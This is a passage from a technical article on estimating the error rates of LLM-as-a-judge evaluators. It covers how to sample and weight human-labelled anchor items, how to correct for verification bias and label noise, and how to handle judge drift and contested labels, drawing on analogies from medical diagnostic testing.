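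Error rates are even harder to estimate when several properties of the items change at once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the same method of eliciting outputs could make them harder to judge for one model and easier for another. If a judge's accuracy depends on such combinations, an evaluator can't measure the effect of each property separately and add the effects together. Four models and five methods make 20 combinations, so 100 labels for each would mean 2,000 in total.

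## Choosing which items humans label

A judge's error rates apply only to items like the ones people labelled, so the evaluator should draw the anchors from the items that the score is about. This takes four steps:

1. Name the population that the score describes. An agent's pass rate on 2,000 benchmark tasks and its pass rate on next month's customers are different quantities, and a sample of the benchmark runs measures only the first.
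2. List every item in that population, including empty answers, runs that hit a time limit and outputs that the judge failed to grade.
3. Give every item a known chance of selection, greater than zero, and let a random number generator pick the anchors.
4. Record that chance next to each anchor's label and verdict.

The simplest method is to shuffle the list and send the first 200 items to the labellers, so that every item has the same chance of being labelled. Chen and colleagues assume in their proofs that whether an item gets a human label depends neither on the judge's verdict nor on what the label would be. Labellers can break this assumption without noticing if they skip long or confusing items and take the next ones instead, because hard items then become rarer among the labelled items than in the evaluation set.

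Items can have unequal chances of selection as long as the evaluator knows those chances. Each anchor gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of items it represents. Suppose the invented judge's evaluation set has 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard items, half of each kind are true passes, and the evaluator labels 50 easy items and 150 hard ones. Each easy anchor represents 20 items and each hard anchor about 6.7. Without weights, the anchors would give a sensitivity of about 0.69 and a specificity of about 0.76, because three quarters of them are hard. Adding up weights instead of counting anchors gives 0.775 and 0.825, the correct values for the evaluation set.

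### What each kind of sample can estimate

| How the evaluator picks anchors | What the raw counts estimate | What the other quantities require |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all items | True rate, Se, Sp and precision | Nothing more |
| At random within each human label | Se and Sp | The true rate |
| At random within each verdict | Precision, and the share of rejected items that are good | The judged rate |
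| At random within each kind of item | All four quantities, for each kind separately | Each kind's share of the evaluation set |
| By convenience | Se and Sp on those items only | Evidence that the judge errs equally often on other items |

Balancing the two classes does no harm if the evaluator picks anchors at random within each class, because the mix of items in each class then stays the same. For example, an evaluator could label a large random sample, then randomly keep 100 passes and 100 failures from it.

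Balancing passes and failures causes problems when they come from different sources, such as real outputs for passes and handwritten examples for failures. Separate sources tend to supply unusually clear-cut cases, as the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns about medical studies. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper about LLM judges in biomedicine, similarly says that synthetic examples can be useful even if they aren't an unbiased sample of natural errors.

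Balanced anchors also give a misleading precision, because the evaluator has chosen the proportion of passes. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a medical study that made this mistake. The study compared 63 patients who had an abscess near the spine with 126 who did not, and reported a precision of 83% for a set of three symptoms. That figure would be right only if a third of such patients had an abscess.

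Convenience samples often leave out the hardest items. One common source is an existing benchmark whose developers removed every item the annotators disagreed about. Suppose annotators agree on 95% of the easy items in the running example and 60% of the hard ones. Keeping only the items they agree on raises the share of easy items from 50% to 61%, and the judge's measured sensitivity from 0.775 to about 0.81. The real error would probably be larger, because the hard items that annotators agree on are likely to be the easier ones.

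Kohn and colleagues give a medical case in which the difference was large. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in leg veins, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study, of 183 consecutive patients, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. In that study, the operator had to decide yes or no even when the scan was unclear. Kohn and colleagues suggest that the first two studies may have excluded unclear scans. The equivalent mistake with an LLM judge is to drop the items on which it answers "unsure" or gives no readable verdict.

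### Choosing items by the judge's verdict

Teams often have people review the items a judge flagged, since those items need action. These labels are good for measuring precision, but estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity based on them can be very different from the real values.

Suppose a safety judge reads 10,000 outputs and flags 400 as violations. (A violation is the positive class in this example, so sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags.) People then label a random 100 of the flagged outputs and a random 100 of the rest:

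| | Labelled | Violations found | Outputs in total | Estimated violations | Estimated acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80 | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 2 | 9,600 | 192 | 9,408 |

The raw counts give a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, and a specificity of 98/118, or 83%. But each labeled output that the judge flagged represents 4 outputs, and each one it didn't flag represents 96. Weighting the labels by these numbers gives a sensitivity of 320/512, or 62.5%, and a specificity of 9,408/9,488, or 99.2%. The judge misses more than a third of violations and rarely raises a false alarm, whereas the raw counts suggest that false alarms are its main problem.

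Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because the test result influences whose condition gets verified. Begg and Greenes (1983) described the problem in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* and proposed the weighting used here. Their method estimates how many unverified patients with a given test result have the disease by applying the share found among verified patients with the same result.

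The error is serious if the evaluator uses the raw rates to correct the score. The judge flagged 4% of the outputs, which the Rogan-Gladen formula converts to a violation rate of −16% with the raw rates and 5.1% with the weighted rates. The table also gives 5.1% directly, since 320 + 192 is 512 violations in 10,000 outputs. The interval around that figure is about ± 2.6 points, slightly narrower than the ± 3.1 points from a simple random sample of 200 labeled outputs. Sampling by verdict is therefore a sound way to measure a violation rate, as long as the evaluator weights the labels.

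Weighting works only if people label a random sample of the outputs in each verdict group. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a prostate cancer study in which men had a biopsy if any of three screening tests was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative tests, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because a separate computer system had found a suspicious area. Researchers can infer almost nothing about the other 220 from one unusual patient. Day and colleagues pass on the recommendation that researchers verify a random share of the people who test negative. A team with an LLM judge can follow it more easily, because labelling an extra output doesn't require an invasive procedure.

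Even with random selection, the corrected sensitivity can be very imprecise. In the example, it depends mostly on the two violations that people found among the 100 unflagged outputs. If they had found one, sensitivity would be 77%, and if they had found four, it would be 45%. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 100 runs from 0.6% to 7%, which puts sensitivity between about 32% and 86%. Narrowing the sensitivity interval to ±10 points would take labeling about 1,100 unflagged outputs.

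Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no patient had both a negative test and confirmed disease. One such patient would have lowered the figure to 70%. A larger study of heart disease had 32 such patients, and having 25 or 40 instead would have changed the corrected sensitivity by only about three percentage points. The total number of labels therefore matters less than the number of missed cases among them.

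*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, selected responses for human labelling based on whether two judges agreed, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The judges graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the 2,748 agreements, so each labelled agreement stood for about 11 responses. After weighting, the main judge, DeepSeek, matched the human label on 91.4% of responses. The unweighted figure would have been about 77%, because half of the labelled responses were disagreements.

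### Correcting each kind of item separately

An evaluator may already have plenty of labels, but with the wrong mix of items. If the judge's error rates differ between kinds of item but are stable within each kind, the evaluator can correct the score separately for each kind and then average:

θ = Σ aₖ (pₖ + Spₖ − 1) / Jₖ

Here aₖ is the share of the evaluation set that belongs to kind k, or *stratum* k, and the other symbols are the judged rate and the judge's accuracy within that stratum. The evaluator can calculate the shares aₖ without human labels by counting long and short items, or easy and hard tasks, in the set. Lee and colleagues would use their separate confusion matrices for short and long responses in this way.

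Suppose 80% of the invented judge's anchors are easy, but only half of the evaluation set is. If the true pass rate is 50% in both groups, the judge passes 50% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones. Correcting each group with its own rates gives (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 0.50 for the easy items and (0.45 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.30 = 0.50 for the hard ones. The average is 50%, which is correct even though easy items are overrepresented among the anchors.

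Stratifying the correction makes the interval much wider. With 200 anchors, half from each class, the hard group's correction relies on only 20 hard passes and 20 hard failures, and J in that group is only 0.30. The interval for the overall score is about ± 25 points even with unlimited judged items. A random sample of 200 anchors would give about ± 9 points with the ordinary correction and ± 16 points with the stratified one. An evaluator who has a random sample therefore shouldn't stratify the Rogan-Gladen correction without a good reason.

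Every stratum also needs labelled items from both classes, pass and fail. If people passed every labelled item in a stratum, the evaluator can't estimate the judge's specificity there and so can't apply the formula.

The number of labels needed to meet this requirement grows quickly with the number of strata. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents whose transcripts fell into 48 strata, defined by four lengths, four types of task and three levels of tool use. They counted a stratum as covered if it had at least five labels in each class, and used the overall error rates for strata that were not covered.

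| Labels available | Share of the target's transcripts covered | Average error of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80% | 7.7 points |

The 600 labels averaged 12.5 per stratum, but they were spread unevenly across the strata and between the classes. As a result, most of the target's transcripts fell in strata with fewer than five labels in at least one class.

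In the same simulation, human labels on a random 12% of the target agent's own transcripts reduced the average error to between 1.8 and 2.0 points. Thousands of labels from elsewhere can therefore leave large errors that a random sample of the target's transcripts avoids. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many transcripts the 12% represents, so we can't tell from this comparison which method needs fewer labels.

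Fewer strata are easier to cover, but each may mix items on which the judge behaves differently. Shen and colleagues form strata of equal size from the judge's stated confidence, and estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates within each. In their tests, this method reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best of the other methods. Unlike the formula above, it also uses the human labels as direct evidence of the true rate in each stratum, so it depends less on dividing by a small J.

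### A random audit of the items being scored

Ameur and colleagues recommend such a sample, which they call an audit, whenever there is a budget for human labels. Their estimator is *augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW). It works as follows:

1. The judge grades every item, and the evaluator records the verdict along with features such as the item's length and type of task.
2. The evaluator sets each item's chance φ of getting a human label. The chance may depend on the verdict and the features, but must be above zero.
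3. A random draw, made independently for each item, decides which ones people label.
4. A statistical model learns from the labelled items to predict m, the probability that a human would pass an item with a given verdict and features. The evaluator splits the items into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others, so that no item's own label affects its prediction.
5. Each unlabelled item contributes its prediction m. Each labelled item contributes m + (Y − m)/φ, where Y is 1 if the human passed it and 0 if not.
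6. The estimate of the true rate is the average of all these contributions.

Dividing by φ makes the prediction errors cancel on average. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for an item that a human would fail, and the item has a 10% chance of getting a label (φ = 0.1). The item contributes 0.8 when it isn't labeled and 0.8 + (0 − 0.8)/0.1 = −7.2 when it is. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−7.2) = 0, which is the correct label. This works for any prediction, so a poor model or a poor judge widens the interval without biasing the estimate.

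If every item has the same chance of getting a label and the evaluator uses the judge's verdict itself as the prediction, the formula reduces to ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI), apart from small differences in how it counts the labels.

In the four-agent simulation described earlier, the average error was 16.8 points with borrowed error rates and 2.3 points with a uniform random audit. The audit's 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time. An ideal correction that used the judge's exact error rates for every kind of transcript had an average error of 1.8 points, so the audit came close to the best possible result without needing those rates. Ameur and colleagues say that a test on real agents with live judges is still to come.

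An evaluator can narrow the interval slightly by labelling more of the items whose human label is hard to predict. The best chance φ of labelling an item is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is largest when m is one half. For the invented judge at a true rate of 50%, hard items should be labelled about 2.2 times as often as easy ones. With 200 labels and unlimited judged items, this narrows the interval to ± 4.8 points, compared with ± 5.1 when every item is equally likely to be labelled.

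Even that small gain assumes that the evaluator knows m in advance. Ameur and colleagues also simulated the realistic case, in which a first random wave of labels is used to estimate m and the estimate guides a second wave. With 20,000 transcripts, the variance of this two-wave design was 7.6% above the ideal, compared with 7.7% when every item had the same chance of being labeled. The two-wave design had a clear advantage only with 100,000 transcripts or more, so most evaluators can safely give every item the same chance.

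Teams should also fix the number of labels in advance. A 95% interval is designed to be checked once, but many teams check it as labels arrive and stop when it looks decisive. In 200 simulated audits that checked the interval after each of 3,000 transcripts, the ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of audits. A *confidence sequence*, a type of interval that stays valid however often teams check it, did so in 99.5%, but it was wider.

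### A calibration set with a missing kind of pair

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how hard it can be to assess a non-random anchor set. The study used GPT-5.4 as a judge to compare criticisms from different reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals, and it estimated the judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of criticisms.

The labelled pairs came from a survey in which scientists named criticisms that only one AI reviewer had made. The researchers drew the 94 dissimilar pairs from these criticisms. For the 70 similar pairs, they took other AI criticisms and searched the remaining reviews for matches by hand. As a result, 85 of the 164 pairs compare two AI criticisms, 79 compare an AI criticism with a human one, and none compares two human ones. In the full set, 34,931 pairs, more than half, compare two human criticisms. The researchers call it a "plausible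 but untested assumption" that the judge's error rates apply to these pairs.

The assumption matters because similar pairs are rare among human reviewers. GPT-5.4 marked 6.0% of the pairs from two different human reviewers as similar, and the correction lowered this to 3.4%. The correction used a specificity of 0.968, an estimate based on three false positives. The corrected rate would be 5.8% if the specificity on human pairs were 0.99, and zero if it were 0.94.

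The judge's specificity may be higher on human pairs than the measured value. In 27 of the 94 dissimilar anchors (29%), the two criticisms were about the same part of the paper, which makes them easier to confuse. That share is about 9% among dissimilar pairs from two human reviewers, according to the judge's own verdicts. If most false positives occur on pairs about the same part of a paper, the judge makes fewer of them on human pairs, and the correction removes too much.

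Despite this problem, the study's finding that AI reviewers make similar criticisms more often than human reviewers still holds, but the size of the difference is less certain. After correction, different AI reviewers made similar criticisms in 20.9% of pairs, roughly six times the human figure. If the judge's specificity on human pairs were 0.99, the ratio would be about 3.6.

The researchers could have tested the assumption by labelling human pairs chosen at random within each of the judge's verdicts. A simple random sample of 200 pairs would contain only about 7 to 12 similar ones. Labelling 100 pairs that the judge called similar and several hundred that it called dissimilar, then weighting the results, would give much more information about both kinds of error.

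### When old anchors can be reused

Human labels are expensive, so teams want to keep them when something in the evaluation changes. Whether they can depends on what changed:

| What changed | Old human labels | Old error rates | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Keep | Discard | Run the new judge on all the old anchors |
| The graded model | Keep for the old model's outputs | Don't assume they carry over | Label a random sample of the new model's outputs |
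| The mix of tasks | Keep | May still hold within each kind of item | Compare the mixes, reweight, and label any new kinds |
| The grading standard | Revise | Discard | Relabel the anchors, then rerun the judge |

Replacing the judge is the easiest change to handle because the outputs and their correct labels stay the same. Running the new judge on the anchors takes little compute and gives its sensitivity and specificity directly. If the evaluator chose the anchors by the old judge's verdicts, the weights must still come from those verdicts because they determined each item's chance of selection.

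The rerun is necessary even for a minor update. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored research proposals on a scale. One new version was more lenient than its predecessor. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 judge calls on anchors before any switch. The team should not use the new judge if its scores have bunched together, and should rescore everything if the order of the items has changed. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scale. For a pass-or-fail judge, a value of J near zero is equivalent to bunched scores.

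The choice of anchors affected this test too. Zhang and Yang deliberately included clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals among their 48 anchors. On these, the new version of the third model, Gemma, was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations. On 220 other proposals, the difference was only 0.11, and its interval included zero.

Rerunning a judge regularly can reveal changes that its provider makes without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixes human-labelled anchors into the stream of items that a judge grades and tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. Only a change in the judge can shift this gap. The method detected a real switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. Its test accounts for constant checking, whereas an ordinary significance test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

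A new graded model requires new labels, because its outputs can contain different kinds of mistakes. It is usually better to use those labels as a random audit and estimate the new model's score from them directly than to test whether the old error rates still apply. Fiedler's results showed that such a test can miss a harmful difference when it uses only a few hundred labels. The old anchors can still help train the prediction model in step 4 above, since a poor prediction doesn't bias the result.

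A change of tasks can reduce a judge's accuracy even if the judge and the graded model stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper about maintaining judges after deployment, calls this "judge drift" and attributes it to changes in user behaviour, incoming cases and the application's policies. The first two change the items. The evaluator can compare the new mix of lengths, topics and task types with the old one without human labels, and reweight the old anchors if they cover every kind of new item. But matching on visible features doesn't prove that the judge's accuracy within each kind is unchanged, so a small random sample of new items is still worth labelling.

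A policy change can make existing labels wrong. If an airline starts to allow refunds that it used to refuse, the correct label for an agent that grants one changes from wrong to right. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the old labels would then penalise the judge for applying the new policy correctly.

A team that labels regularly doesn't have to notice each change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system where people label about 300 explanations a week. The team samples separately from explanations that the judge approved, sent for revision or dropped, and favours newer catalogue items, where problems are most likely. This is a good way to find new problems early. But new items and rejected explanations are more common in the sample than in the catalogue, so to estimate error rates for the whole catalogue, a team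 would have to record each item's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

### What to report about the anchors

Kohn and colleagues complain that some medical studies don't say how they chose their patients, and that unequal numbers of sick and healthy people can make separately recruited groups look like one natural sample. Medicine has a 25-item checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy, called STARD. A report on an LLM judge needs less than that, but it should give enough detail for a reader to recalculate the error rates and decide whether they apply:

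- the population that the score describes, and any items left out of the list
- how the evaluator chose the anchors, with each item's chance of selection or weight
- the four counts of the confusion matrix, before weighting, for each stratum and each graded model
- the number of separate tasks or documents behind the anchors
- the exact judge model, its prompt, and whether any anchors helped to tune it
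- who labelled the anchors, under what instructions, and whether they could see the judge's verdicts
- what happened to unclear items and missing verdicts

The last two are easy to leave out but can change the results. Ravikumar discloses that the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which tends to bias human labels towards that verdict. In the same audit, the judge sometimes omitted an item when it graded several at once, and these omissions were recorded as titles missing from the catalogue. They made up about 1% of items, which is as large as some of the rates the audit was meant to measure.

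For the earlier worked example, a full statement could be as short as this: "The score describes 2,200 outputs from one model, each on a separate task. We drew 200 at random with equal probability, and two people labelled them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge passed 78 of the 100 outputs that the labellers passed and failed 83 of the 100 that they failed. We excluded no outputs, and we finished the judge's prompt before drawing the sample."

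## When the human labels are wrong or disputed

A confusion matrix compares the judge's labels with human labels on the anchors, and the human labels are sometimes wrong too. The usual corrections don't account for these errors. Lee and colleagues, for example, treat the human labels in the calibration data as true.

Suppose a judge's real sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and the labellers' are both 0.95. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the judge does no worse on the items that the labellers got wrong than on other items of the same class. If 200 of 4,000 items are good, the counts are:

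| | Items | Labellers pass | Judge also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 200 | 190 | 171 |
| Bad items | 3,800 | 190 | 19 |
| Total | 4,000 | 380 | 190 |

Bad items are 19 times as common as good ones, so the labellers' 5% error rate on bad items produces as many labelled passes as the good items do. The judge correctly fails most of these mislabelled items, but each one counts as a false negative. As a result, the judge passes only 190 of the 380 labelled passes, and its measured sensitivity is 0.50 instead of 0.90.

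If v is the share of labelled passes that really are good, and u the share of labelled failures that really are bad, then

measured Se = Se − (1 − v)J and measured Sp = Sp − (1 − u)J

The damage is greatest in whichever class is rare:

| Share of items that are good | v | Measured Se | Measured Sp | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
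| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.997 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The measured rates therefore change with the share of good items, even if the item mix within each class stays the same. Suppose an evaluator measures sensitivity and specificity of 0.86 each on a model whose outputs are half good, then uses those rates for a model with 5% good outputs. The judge passes 14% of the second model's outputs, so the Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the share of good outputs as (0.14 + 0.86 − 1) / 0.72 = 0%.

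Random anchors from the second model would give 9.5%, the share of items that the labellers would pass. Up to now, the true rate θ has meant this share. With imperfect labellers, this share differs from the share of good items, and Choi and colleagues show that the same correction can convert one into the other. Subtracting the labellers' false-pass rate and dividing by their own J gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 5%.

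This second correction needs the labellers' error rates, which an evaluator can only estimate from items whose correct label is known. If the labellers wrongly passed 5 of 100 items known to be bad, the Wilson interval for their false-pass rate runs from 2% to 11%. Across that range, the corrected share of good items falls from 8% to below zero. Choi and colleagues point out that labelling more of the evaluation set doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If nobody knows how reliable the labellers are, one label per item can't determine the share of good items without further assumptions.

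### Mistakes that the judge and the labellers share

When errors in the human labels are independent of the judge's errors, the judge looks worse than it is. Kohn and colleagues consider independent errors the less common kind in medicine, because the test and the reference standard both tend to get mild or unusual cases wrong. In the same way, an LLM judge and its labellers could both accept a fluent answer with a wrong number, or overlook the same exception in a long policy.

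One example is a study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27, so its real sensitivity was 37%. The traditional standard, growing the bacteria in a culture, detected only 8. The genetic test was positive for 5 of those 8, so its apparent sensitivity is 62.5% if the culture results are treated as correct. The other 5 infections it detected would then count as false alarms.

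How far shared mistakes can move the figures depends on how many there are. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) studies medical models checked against labels that an LLM wrote, and *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates the best and worst cases. For the judge and labellers above, the same approach gives these measured sensitivities:

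| Share of items that are good | Judge repeats none of the labellers' mistakes | Independent mistakes | Judge repeats all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The judge's real sensitivity is 0.90 throughout. An evaluator who knew both of the labellers' error rates exactly would still need to know how often the labellers and the judge make mistakes on the same items.

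Choi and colleagues also give a formula that uses the labellers' error rates to recover the judge's real ones, assuming that the judge and the labellers make mistakes independently. When they do, the formula correctly turns the measured sensitivity of 0.50 back into 0.90. If the judge repeated all the labellers' mistakes and half the items were good, the formula would make the judge look perfect. If only 5% were good, it would give a sensitivity of 1.9, which is impossible and so shows that the assumption is false.

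### Labellers who see the verdict

Labellers who see the judge's verdict before deciding may adopt its mistakes. In the example where half the items are good, the measured sensitivity would rise from 0.86 to 0.93 if the labellers copied the verdict on half of the items.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. Participants assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to quotes from community discussions. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

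Participants adopted many of Llama's suggestions. Llama's F1 score was 0.44 against labels from people working alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident in their answers. They also had no significant effect on how often people failed simple comprehension checks, so those checks would not have revealed that the suggestions were influencing the labels. The tasks were subjective and had several plausible answers, and the effect may be smaller where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

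Medical researchers therefore try to keep the test and the reference standard independent. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of heart failure in which two cardiologists made the reference diagnosis after seeing the chest X-rays but not the blood test under study. The study found that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which shows only that the cardiologists had relied on that sign.

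Ravikumar's audit of recommended titles had problems with its human labels twice. In the first round of labelling, the annotator chose from catalogue entries that the matching program under test had retrieved. If the program missed a match, the annotator couldn't see it either, so the program's estimated sensitivity was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels.

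In the second round, the candidates came from a separate index, but the form showed the LLM judge's verdict. Ravikumar later had 59 items relabelled with the verdict hidden, and 56 of the labels stayed the same. That is reassuring but doesn't rule out that seeing the verdict influenced the labels. Half of the eight candidate entries had also changed, and all three disagreements involved those entries. A check of that size would have detected a ten-point effect only about a third of the time.

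Hiding the judge's verdict from labellers takes little effort, but removing the verdict column from the form isn't enough. A batch of only flagged outputs also reveals the verdict, so evaluators who sample by verdict should shuffle flagged and unflagged outputs together. Labellers shouldn't see the judge's written explanation either.

### Items with more than one defensible label

Some disagreements between labellers are mistakes, and a majority vote removes many of these. If three labellers each err independently on 5% of items, their majority errs on 0.7%. When 5% of items are good, using the majority label instead of a single labeller's raises the judge's measured sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.80. This is still ten points below the true value, because even an error rate below 1% has a large effect when good items are rare. A vote helps much less if all three labellers misread the same instruction.

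Expert adjudication is better for disputes that specialist knowledge can settle, though it doesn't settle all of them. On VerifyBench, a benchmark where judges decide whether an answer matches a reference answer, at least two people labelled each item and a third resolved disputes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) still found some labels hard to adjudicate among the items on which models disagreed most.

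Other items have no single correct label because the instructions allow more than one reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It can arise because the labeller lacks context or because a word such as "toxic" is loosely defined. Most labelling forms still require one answer, which is known as a forced choice.

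Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 40 are clear passes, 40 are clear failures and 20 could reasonably be either. If the labellers pass all 20 doubtful outputs and the judge fails them all, the judge's measured sensitivity is 40/60, or 0.67, although all its verdicts are defensible. A judge that passed the doubtful outputs, as the labellers did, would have a higher measured sensitivity even if it made a few mistakes on the clear ones.

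Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a *response set*, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. They compared response sets with forced choices, where the rater picks one answer, on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each LLM judge rated every item ten times in each format. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated human response sets under a range of assumptions. For each measure of agreement, they then checked how well the top-scoring judge would perform at filtering content or estimating how common a property is.

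The judges differed widely in how they chose an answer when in doubt. When rating the fluency of summaries, judges that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge. In the final version of their paper, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that selecting judges by forced-choice agreement produced judges up to 31% worse than selecting them by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, the best judge of toxicity, Mistral Small, ranked second to last under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

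These results show how badly forced choice can mislead but not its typical effect, because the human response sets were simulated and 31% is the largest loss. On one of the language-inference tasks, both approaches picked the same judge. One forced-choice measure compares the full distribution of human answers with the judge's. It did nearly as well as response sets until raters who had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one about 20% to 30% of the time.

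The simplest remedy is to tell both the labellers and the judge how to resolve doubt, for example by failing an output if any reasonable reading of the policy forbids it. A clearly defined "maybe" option also works. Guerdan and colleagues prove that without such a rule, forced choices can't reveal labellers' response sets, meaning all the labels they consider reasonable, because infinitely many patterns of response sets would produce the same choices. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in the researchers' experiments.

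### Keeping contested items in the results

As explained earlier, dropping the items that labellers can't agree on leaves an anchor set that is too easy. Dropping even a few can matter when they come from a small group. Ravikumar's annotator left four of 205 titles undecided, and the audit excluded them. Two of them were among the few film titles that the judge had placed outside the catalogue, which left only three labels in that group.

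It is better to give contested items their own column. Here is an invented example with 200 anchors:

| | Agreed pass | Agreed fail | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 75 | 9 | 14 |
| **Judge: fail** | 10 | 76 | 16 |
| **Total** | 85 | 85 | 30 |

Without the contested items, sensitivity is 0.88 and specificity is 0.89. They would rise to 0.90 and 0.91 if the judge were right on all 30 contested items, and fall to 0.74 and 0.77 if it were wrong on all of them. An evaluator can report these ranges alongside the table and use them to decide whether to pay an expert to settle the contested items. Here Youden's J could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.81, so the expert is probably worth paying for.

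A judge that can answer "unsure" also needs a third row. For medical tests with intermediate results, Kohn and colleagues recommend reporting how often each of the three results occurs among people with and without the disease. They advise against using the terms sensitivity and specificity when there are three results, because the terms then have no consistent meaning.

### Rechecking the labels

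When passes are rare, rechecking every labelled pass is the most useful step. In the first example, that means 380 of the 4,000 items, or about 19 in a set of 200 anchors. An accurate recheck removes the 190 bad items from the labelled passes and returns the measured sensitivity to 171/190, or 0.90. The evaluator chooses items to recheck by their human label, so this procedure doesn't favour the judge. When failures are rare, it is more useful to recheck the labelled failures.

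A second label on a random subset of anchors shows how consistent the labellers are. Two people who each err independently on 5% of items will disagree on 9.5% of them. An evaluator who finds 9 disagreements in 100 double-labelled items could therefore estimate an error rate of about 5% per person, with a range from roughly 2.5% to 9%. This estimate assumes that both people err equally often on both classes and make their mistakes independently. Without those assumptions, two sets of labels can't determine the error rates, because they supply only three numbers (each person's pass rate and how often both pass an item) for five unknowns (the share of good items and two error rates per person).

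Many teams recheck only the items on which the judge and the labellers disagree. This corrects most label errors if the judge's mistakes are independent of the labellers'. With half the items good, the measured sensitivity becomes 0.905, close to the real 0.90. But this recheck misses items that both got wrong. If the judge repeats all of the labellers' mistakes, the recheck corrects none of them, and the measured sensitivity stays at 0.95.

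Medical studies have a similar bias when the test result determines which reference standard a patient gets. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of whether adults who can fully straighten an injured elbow have a fracture. All 647 patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had one, and the researchers followed up the other 253 to see whether problems developed. Judging by the fracture rate among the 58, about six of those 253 had a fracture that the follow-up missed. The researchers counted these missed fractures as correct negative results, which made the test look better.

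The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well, and to weight the results accordingly. This also tests whether the judge and the human labelers make the same mistakes. In the example with half the items good, fewer than 1 in 100 rechecked agreements would be wrong if mistakes were independent, and about 5 would be wrong if they were fully shared. The rechecker shouldn't know which label came from the judge.

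### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Latent-class models treat the correct label as unknown and estimate the error rates from how often several graders agree. This usually requires the graders' mistakes to be *conditionally independent*, meaning that within the good items, and within the bad items, one grader's mistake must not make another's more likely.

For three judges that satisfy this condition and have a J above zero, Ameur and colleagues give the calculation. The covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2 is

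c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂

and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. A fourth quantity, the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own pass rates, is

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

In these formulas, θ is the share of items that are good. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ)). If that ratio is 2.25, θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the sign of T shows which. Given θ, the covariances determine each J, and each judge's J and pass rate then determine its sensitivity and specificity.

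The method attributes all agreement beyond chance to the judges' ability to recognise good items. If the judges also share mistakes, the method counts the resulting agreement as accuracy.

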